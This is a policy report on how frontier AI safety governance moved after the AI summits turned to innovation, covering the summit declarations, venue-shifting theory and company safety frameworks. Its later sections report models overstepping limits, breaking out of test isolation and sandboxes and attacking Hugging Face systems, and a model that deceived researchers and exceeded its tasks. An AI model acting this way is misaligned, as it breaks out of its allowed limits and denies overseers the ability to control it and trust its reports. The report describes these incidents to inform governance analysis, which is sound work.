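# Where frontier AI safety governance went after the AI summits turned to innovation

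## What the AI summits did for frontier safety, and what they stopped doing

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings that began in November 2023, when the British government invited ministers, company heads and researchers to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Switzerland has announced a fifth for 2027 in Geneva, according to the Brookings commentary *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Between the first and fourth meetings, the dangers that had prompted the series dropped out of the governments' joint declarations.

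### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or beyond the capability of the most powerful ones now in use. A general-purpose system can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, whereas a narrow one does a single job, such as reading X-rays. The definition comes from the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short guide that officials wrote before the first meeting. The frontier moves as the technology improves, so a model that was there in 2023 is far behind it today.

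The British officials were concerned about two kinds of danger. One was misuse, where a model helps someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system stops acting as the people responsible for it intend. Both are hard to plan for because even developers sometimes cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. Frontier safety is the work on such severe risks, from testing models for dangerous abilities to deciding what to do when a test reveals one.

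Britain deliberately kept the scope narrow because it thought existing international processes, including those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, were the best place to deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation. Some participants at Bletchley disagreed. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records their suggestion that these wider harms could also pose an urgent threat to democracy and human rights.

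### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 people attended the first summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the opening day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint declaration, published by the UK Government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, deliberate or accidental, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The countries and the EU agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and keep it current as capabilities grew. Each country would also write risk-based policies under its own law, with better testing tools and more openness from developers.

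The declaration is non-binding. Its value lay mostly in who signed it, since two rivals had accepted the same description of the danger and agreed to keep meeting about it.

On the second day, a smaller group without China took up more practical business. Ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders test new models for harmful capabilities before and after release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, the first government body set up to run such tests. The countries at the summit also backed a report on the state of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

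Participants also raised tougher measures. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need to become legally binding. Others proposed that governments might presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe, or might test models early in their training. The participants agreed to defer these ideas to the summits in South Korea and France, so those two meetings can fairly be judged on how they handled them.

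### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit, which South Korea and Britain co-chaired on 21 and 22 May 2024, went further on frontier risk than any other in the series. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they measure dangerous capabilities and respond to them. The leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had discussed testing at Bletchley, said they aimed to link government AI institutes in an international network. They also began to widen the subject by describing safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals.

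Ministers from 27 countries and the EU produced the most exact wording. Their statement, in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes two routes to severe risk. A model could meaningfully help non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, bypassing its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

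The ministers then planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without countermeasures, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This was the most consequential item on the Seoul agenda because a threshold, unlike a general warning about catastrophe, gives developers and regulators something specific to check a model against.

The governments at Seoul agreed on a sharper text than the Bletchley Declaration, but without China, one of the two countries that lead the technology. China joined the discussions, but the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory. Brazil and Ireland, which had both joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new signatories.

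### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the third meeting the AI Action Summit, co-chaired it with India and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025. The closing statement covers digital divides, jobs, energy use, market concentration and AI in the public interest. In its one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments from those meetings, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or thresholds. Elsewhere, they reaffirmed their commitment to two new United Nations bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel.

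The official English text, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists the same 60. Press reports of 58 and of 60 signatories are both correct, because some count the two organisations and others don't.

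China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons. The British government found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. According to *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a European Policy Centre commentary, the American delegation had objected to references to existential risk, the environment and a role for the UN. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Four other countries that signed at Bletchley (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) are also missing from the list of Paris signatories.

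The Seoul plan for thresholds continued in Paris as an expert session. The OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute a few days after the summit) brought together people from AI companies, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. Many would like to copy the aviation model, in which the American regulator holds that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Several participants saw obstacles to setting any such number for frontier AI, because the systems keep changing, they can do so many different things, and there are few past incidents to count. Others answered that the nuclear industry was also young when it started to discuss thresholds.

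The experts noticed that company frameworks had converged on similar dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems acting autonomously. Nine months earlier, ministers had hoped to have proposals by this point, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the account of the session published on the OECD's AI policy site, ends with open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

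Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, gave a harsher account in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that participants had to organise their own presentations on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city, and that the organisers relegated discussion of Bengio's finished science report to a back room. He belongs to the community whose subject lost its place on the agenda, and he is plainly irritated, but the closing statement supports his account, at least on what governments were willing to put in writing.

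### New Delhi, February 2026

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. India opened it to 300,000 people, and Brookings described the summit as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

The New Delhi Declaration covers seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to computing resources. The words "frontier", "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. The closest passage is under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". There the signatories recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of voluntary industry-led measures, and added that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They did not specify what the security is meant to protect against.

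India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Lower figures in the press are earlier counts. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 names on 21 February and 91 three days later. The United States and the United Kingdom rejoined the endorsers, who also include China and Russia. Of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the New Delhi list.

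| Government text | Severe frontier risks | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Described | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Described in detail, with a plan for thresholds | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | Not described; praise for the earlier summits | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |

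The United States and China have both endorsed two of the summit declarations, those from Bletchley and New Delhi, and only the Bletchley declaration deals with frontier risk. The United States also committed to little in New Delhi, since the declaration refers repeatedly to voluntary and non-binding arrangements. The head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

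At the New Delhi summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the world could be a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work, could arrive within five years, a shorter estimate than he had given the year before. Both forecasts appear in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Altman also called for an international AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

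Governments wrote about catastrophic harm when such systems seemed remote, so it is strange that they stopped once the builders expected them within a few years, even if executives have products to sell and their dates may be off. The companies' own promises in New Delhi were also mild, covering statistics on how people use AI and tests in more languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that people in the corridors had discussed dangers such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" but that none of it had reached the official outcome (quoted in Nolan 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, *Fortune*).

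Several pressures moved the summits' focus from safety to innovation. The Trump administration thought regulation would slow American AI while the country was openly competing with China. Hosts wanted investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion around the time of the Paris summit, and an Indian minister spoke of more than $200 billion in New Delhi. Many countries that joined later worried most about missing out on the technology.

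### The claim that the work moved

These changes don't prove that governments gave up on frontier safety. After the New Delhi summit, Brookings argued that safety persists as a practical matter of testing and standards. The American AI institute dropped "safety" from its name but was still convening its foreign counterparts. Bengio also presented a new edition of the science report at the summit.

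Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further after Paris and advised against trying to steer the summits back to Bletchley's aims. He thought a meeting that covered extreme risk, economic growth and social inclusion together would produce watered-down results on all three. He wanted separate channels for safety and security, staffed by technical and security experts and confined to the most advanced models. In his RUSI commentary, he added that Washington would find this easier to accept because it requires no broad regulation of the economy.

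AIGI, Oxford University's AI governance initiative, urged organisers to keep the summits focused on advanced AI, with a separate track for high-stakes safety. It argued that no other forum dealt specifically with frontier systems. If that was correct, frontier safety had no equivalent forum once the summits moved away from it.

It is unclear whether frontier safety governance has continued elsewhere. Government institutes, company frameworks, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the new UN bodies and meetings of scientists may together have taken over what the summits began. To do so, they would also have to take on the work the summits left unfinished, such as the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul.

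## What it means for an issue to change forum, and how to tell whether it did

Governments have moved contested subjects between international forums for decades. Venue shifting is the general term for this, whether the move is planned or happens by default. The move matters because forums differ in their members, voting rules and powers, and governments often send different ministries to each. Intellectual property is the best-studied example.

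### How patents went from WIPO to the WTO

In the 1970s, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in which each country has one vote, was the main place to negotiate patent rules. American companies, which thought developing countries protected their inventions too weakly, pressed WIPO to update the Paris Convention, an international patent treaty. According to *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014), developing countries instead demanded lower minimum standards for themselves in talks during the 1980s, and the rich countries could not get their own proposals through.

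By then the companies had won over the US government and its allies, who took intellectual property to the GATT, the trade agreement that the World Trade Organization (WTO) later absorbed. A new round of trade talks opened in 1986. Its mandate left room for WIPO's own work, and developing countries expected to discuss little more than counterfeit goods. The United States wanted a full agreement on intellectual property and threatened trade sanctions to get it. Developing countries gave way because they feared exclusion from the new trading system. The resulting 1994 agreement, TRIPS, was almost identical to a take-it-or-leave-it draft from the GATT secretariat.

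TRIPS set minimum standards for every WTO member, and members could enforce them through the WTO's dispute procedure. The standards were modelled closely on American and European law. Countries that had joined to sell their goods abroad had to change their laws and institutions, and *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010) describes these changes as profound and costly. The rich countries had found a forum where they could offer market access in exchange for patent protection. WIPO survived, at first by helping countries comply with rules written elsewhere, and later recovered part of its role when WTO negotiations stalled.

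Developing countries and campaign groups then used the same method, raising their objections to TRIPS in forums on public health, biodiversity, plant genetic resources and human rights. Intellectual property rose to the top of the agenda at the World Health Organization, which had previously had little to do with it. Some of these efforts led to treaties, others to non-binding declarations or new interpretations of existing agreements.

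The biodiversity effort had begun while the TRIPS talks were still under way. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity required governments to share the profits from genetic resources with the countries that supplied them. The United States objected and did not ratify it. According to *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004), the convention had little effect on how genetic resources changed hands, partly because relatively weak environment ministries had negotiated it. Powerful states that wanted to protect the WTO rules found it a convenient "holding pen" for complaints. Trade ministers from the same governments had meanwhile agreed to review the TRIPS rules on plants in 1998, but by the end of 2003 they had barely started.

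A subject can gain a busy agenda in another forum and still lose most of its influence if the people who attend cannot commit their governments, so counting new AI forums can be misleading.

### Forum shopping and regime complexes

Helfer (2009), in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, treats such moves as a deliberate strategy, which he calls regime shifting. Forum shopping is the narrower practice of choosing among existing forums for a particular purpose. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, studied trade complaints, which a government can often bring at the WTO, under a regional agreement, or not at all. He argues that the choice depends on whether the government wants to set a precedent that affects all its trading partners, set one that affects only a few, or set none.

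*Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) includes the specialisation of government agencies among the causes of forum shopping, so a government's choice of forum does not always reflect a single considered plan. An agriculture ministry and a trade ministry may pursue different policies in the forums where each has a seat.

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject, with none in charge of the others. Raustiala and Victor counted five such institutions for plant genetic resources, with no agreed way to settle conflicts between their rules. They expected older rules to constrain newer ones and contradictions to be concentrated where institutions overlapped, and the history largely matched both expectations. Negotiators usually tried to avoid contradictions, but sometimes created them to force a change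 in another forum.

Raustiala and Victor also noticed that large conferences with a public deadline tended to reach agreement, in wording broad enough to hide the disputes. Specialised bodies moved fast when the main parties already agreed and stalled when they did not. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization accepted national ownership of plant genetic resources in 1991, before the biodiversity convention did, but then did little during a dispute over seed collections until the parties had worked out a solution, which became a treaty in 2002. If this pattern holds, a technical body for frontier AI could make quick progress on test methods but very little on risk thresholds, where agreement might require a company to hold back a model.

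### Deliberate shifting, drift and parallel growth

Patents moved to the WTO by design. Morse and Keohane use a wider term, contested multilateralism, for cases where states or other actors use one international institution to challenge another. They set three conditions: an institution with a mission and established rules already exists; a dissatisfied coalition turns to a different institution, old or new; and the rules of that second institution conflict with the original ones or change them significantly. They exclude "emanations", which are bodies that an institution itself creates.

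Such a challenge can also change the old forum without replacing it. European courts twice struck down EU rules that carried out UN Security Council sanctions against a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, because he had no fair way to contest them. Between the two rulings, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and it later strengthened the office. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* (2020) argues that a challenge can work because it is burdensome, which shows that the dissatisfied states are serious.

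Drift happens when the old forum stops dealing with an issue and work continues wherever there happen to be staff and a mandate. It needs no coalition, and nobody chooses a successor. In parallel growth, the other forum arises for separate reasons and would have existed even if the first had never changed.

These explanations leave different evidence. If the shift was deliberate, someone should have brought the issue to the new forum, and a task should start there around the time it stops in the old one. Drift tends to leave tasks that nobody picked up. With parallel growth, the new forum's starting date is unrelated to the old one's decline.

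### What the dates show

The first company frameworks and the earliest government testing team predate the summits' turn to innovation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, traces the Seoul promises to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. According to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Britain's AI institute began as a taskforce in April 2023, seven months before Bletchley.

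| Forum | Early steps | Connection to the summits |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2023; Google DeepMind, 2024 | Companies started them; Seoul extended the practice |
| UK AI institute | Taskforce, April 2023; institute, November 2023 | Began before Bletchley and took its new form there |
| US AI institute | November 2023 | Announced at the time of Bletchley |
| International AI Safety Report | Backed in November 2023; interim edition, May 2024 | A product of the summits |
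| Network of AI institutes | Agreed in May 2024; first meeting, November 2024 | A product of the summits |
| EU code of practice | First drafts before the Paris summit | Based on EU law, with ideas from the summit promises |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | Agreed in the UN's Global Digital Compact, September 2024; first Dialogue, July 2026 | A separate UN process, endorsed in Paris |

Every forum in the table was running or planned before the summits turned away from frontier risk in Paris, so none of them can have begun as a response. "Migration" therefore poorly describes how they came about.

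When a body took on a task and who gave it that task are better evidence of a change of forum than when the body was founded. An existing body can take on a task long after its creation, as the GATT did when it took up intellectual property at nearly forty years old. For frontier safety, the obvious task to trace is the Seoul plan for thresholds, which was still unfinished after Paris.

It is also hard to find a coalition of states that moved frontier safety out of the summits. The series had few rules to contest and no permanent secretariat, and each host largely set its own agenda. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a January 2025 memo for Oxford's AIGI, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues observed that the early hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety that later ones might lack. They also warned that parallel efforts could draw political attention away and cause the series to lose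 focus. A month later, France widened the agenda without assigning the displaced work to anyone.

The AI case therefore combines parallel growth with drift. The company frameworks, the EU code and the UN bodies began separately from the summits, although the summits influenced the first two. The Network and the science report are closer to what Morse and Keohane call emanations. The summits created them while leaders still cared about frontier risk, and both continued after leaders turned to other things. Deliberate shifting has remained mostly a proposal.

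### Who thought the work had moved

That proposal appeared almost immediately after Paris, when Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested in a RUSI commentary which bodies could run the separate safety channels he wanted. The British and American institutes would test models together and help companies strengthen their frameworks. They could later bring in allied countries, perhaps through the Network, and a state such as Singapore could help build common ground with China.

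Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), called Paris a setback but saw work continuing in the drafts of the EU code and at Britain's institute. They suggested that the EU and Britain could form a bloc on AI risk. They thought frontier governance might need a new forum if the summits could not give it its own track. They pointed to the 1955 Geneva conference on civilian nuclear technology, where technical exchange helped start discussion between Cold War rivals.

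By the time of the New Delhi summit, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) was recommending "splintering to scale", in which small meetings of experts or regional groups would develop and test solutions that larger gatherings could adopt later. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, favoured the UN, whose Dialogue and Panel could propose compatible safety frameworks and testing criteria. An update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Oxford group's call for a separate frontier track inside the summits.

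These writers disagree about the destination, and most are recommending a move. Only a few of their claims, such as Campos and Touzet's about the EU drafts, are evidence that work was under way elsewhere.

Others saw decline. After the Paris summit, Torchio wrote of a dramatic shift away from AI safety, though she thought it too early to say whether international AI governance was finished. She wanted Europe to stay engaged with the summits, which she considered the best hope for coordination. Anda Bologa was blunter a year later, writing in CEPA's *AI summitry growth beats safety* (2026) that the world of Bletchley, with its talk of testing and shared research, "has vanished". She based this on the New Delhi declaration and the speeches there, which are good evidence about the summits but not about the testing institutes, whose work does not depend on what leaders say at summits.

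### Five functions to measure against

Judging between these views requires knowing what the early summits did. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues credit them with regular high-level meetings that pushed governments and companies to act. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead lists shared evidence, an occasion for governments to announce policies, and a place to align national rules and strike agreements with companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh emphasises the science, the scrutiny of company frameworks and cooperation across geopolitical divides. Together, these accounts suggest five functions.

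1. Leaders' attention. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues think that the involvement of heads of government strengthened safety teams inside AI companies. A general interest in AI would not be enough to preserve this function. G7 leaders scheduled a formal session with AI executives at Evian in June 2026, only the second such session with business in the group's history, according to Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*. It would count here only if the leaders dealt with severe risks.

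2. Promises from companies. The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul were due before the Paris summit, but Campos and Touzet report that the official programme in Paris included no follow-up. For this function to continue, someone outside the companies has to ask for the promises and check whether developers keep them.

3. A shared scientific account of risk. Governments that disagree about policy should still be able to work from the same evidence. Chatham House noted in February 2026 that the United States had not backed the AI Safety Report, so this function was already weaker than it had been at Bletchley.

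4. Government testing of models. Kore and Dhawan recount that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, obtained promises of access to unreleased models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The test is whether governments still get that access, and whether a bad result can change what a company does.

5. The United States and China in one forum. Both must take part, and frontier risk must be on the agenda. In Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from July, the two countries were moving further apart.

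The list omits risk thresholds because the summits never produced any, so a forum that agreed on thresholds would be doing more than the summits did.

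## What companies promised in Seoul and what their safety frameworks do

AI companies made their most detailed summit promises in Seoul, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments. The first sixteen signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. Four more companies signed later. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

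### The eight clauses

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in a database of AI policy documents, has eight numbered clauses. Each company promised to:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without countermeasures, monitor how close each model comes to them, and explain how it chose them.
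3. Explain how it will keep risk below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy.
4. Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, if no countermeasure is enough, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
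5. Keep investing in its ability to assess and reduce these risks.
6. Assign people and resources to the work, and keep reviewing its internal rules.
7. Publish how it is carrying out the first six promises, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It should share the withheld details with trusted bodies, such as its home government.
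8. Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its models, its framework and its compliance.

The companies were to demonstrate all this by publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025.

Clause 4 is the strongest promise in the text, and it has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But the company sets the thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and also judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. Clause 8 is weaker than it looks, since a company could satisfy it by explaining that outsiders play no part.

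The signatories also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The commitments allow them to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons.

### From threshold to release: OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is a recent example of a framework in use.

The process begins with a threshold, which a company could define by risk. For example, it could require that a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a few percentage points. Such numbers are hard to estimate reliably, so developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do and are easier to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, one of which covers biology and chemistry and another cybersecurity.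 A model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. After more tests, the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

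A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring, and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, among the restrictions. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

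Under OpenAI's framework, staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who make the final decision and may accept some remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating. When a model crosses a threshold, the company must therefore add protection and satisfy itself that the protection is enough, but crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily prevent the model's release.

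The framework also lets OpenAI's leaders make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI can also adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The institute's reviewers recommended removing the leaders' power to override the advisory group.

Testing can itself be dangerous. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models broke through the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In August 2026, the company paused frontier training and moved resources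 to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company was also rewriting its safety framework.

### How many companies published, and how much

By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures, including all three Chinese signatories.

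Two of the companies that missed the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai, still had not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, sixteen months later. Mistral received the lowest overall score of the nine companies in the index. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the grading penalises developers who release their model weights, because their customers can build in the controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. Meta made the same promise and has also released the weights of many models, and it did publish a framework.

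The published documents are also thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that these are harsh standards for a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so immature science explains only part of the low scores.

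Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for promises to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. None promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, one of the two dangers that prompted the Bletchley summit. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do in this area.

The frameworks are particularly weak on thresholds. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because most relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. This makes it hard for outsiders to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, even though the signatories had agreed that this should be possible.

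Both scorecards have limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its document promises. Their team includes Siméon Campos, who had called the Paris summit a setback, and Axios noted that several of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers have strong concerns about advanced AI. But the science report, written by a much broader group of experts, offers little reassurance either. According to the report, the frameworks are the most detailed voluntary risk management now in use, though their effectiveness is uncertain, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

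### Promises that companies later loosened

Several frameworks became weaker after publication.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside teams test safeguards; the company notifies law enforcement immediately | No promise of outside tests of safeguards; the company "may" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | One threshold gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example; three named councils oversee decisions | The threshold refers only to a substantial acceleration; an unnamed "appropriate governance function" oversees decisions |
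| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | The company pauses if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place before a model reaches the next danger level | No promise to pause alone |

Stelling and colleagues documented the first two cases and found no clear justification for the changes. Google DeepMind also added a provision that allows it to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. The researchers caution that a company might simplify its public document while strengthening its internal practice. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened unless the company publishes its reasons.

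Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because the company had started the practice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of capability and the safeguards needed at each. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not meet those requirements in time. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi summit ended. Semafor reported that an executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense while "competitors are blazing ahead".

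Version 3.0 replaces the pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provisions for external review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company has revised the policy four times since then, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

Anthropic published its reasons at length, so it kept the Seoul promise to explain changes. The new policy is harder to reconcile with clause 4, which commits companies not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below the threshold, whatever others are doing. The argument about competitors has some force, since a careful company that stops alone may leave the frontier to less careful ones, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google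 DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and its reviewers feared a race to the bottom.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

At later summits, governments did not ask companies to fix the promises they made in Seoul. Instead, in February 2026, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a voluntary agreement with global developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

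The commitment has two parts. First, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, which should help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Second, companies will strengthen their tests of how models perform in different languages and cultural settings. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed the second part as a clear though non-binding requirement that followed years of research and advocacy.

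Both promises could be useful, especially for countries whose languages developers have neglected. They are also much easier to keep than the Seoul Commitments, because neither involves a danger threshold or could require a company to withhold a model.

Multilingual testing has some bearing on frontier safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, cites emerging evidence that models can behave less safely outside English. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Whether the fault lies in the models, the filters that companies place around them, or both is unclear, so the forum recommends testing each separately. A model that refuses to help with a pathogen in English but agrees in another language has a serious gap, and the New Delhi promise could help close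 it if companies include dangerous requests in their tests.

### Evidence that the rules bind, and evidence that they don't

The best evidence that safety rules can hold back a product came in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

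This was a real sacrifice, and no law or summit forced OpenAI to make it. But it is weaker evidence for the Seoul model than it seems. The reported failures concerned alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends, while the thresholds in OpenAI's framework describe what a model can do. OpenAI seems to have applied a broader internal standard, which it could change without breaking a published promise. A model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason for the delay. And the delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

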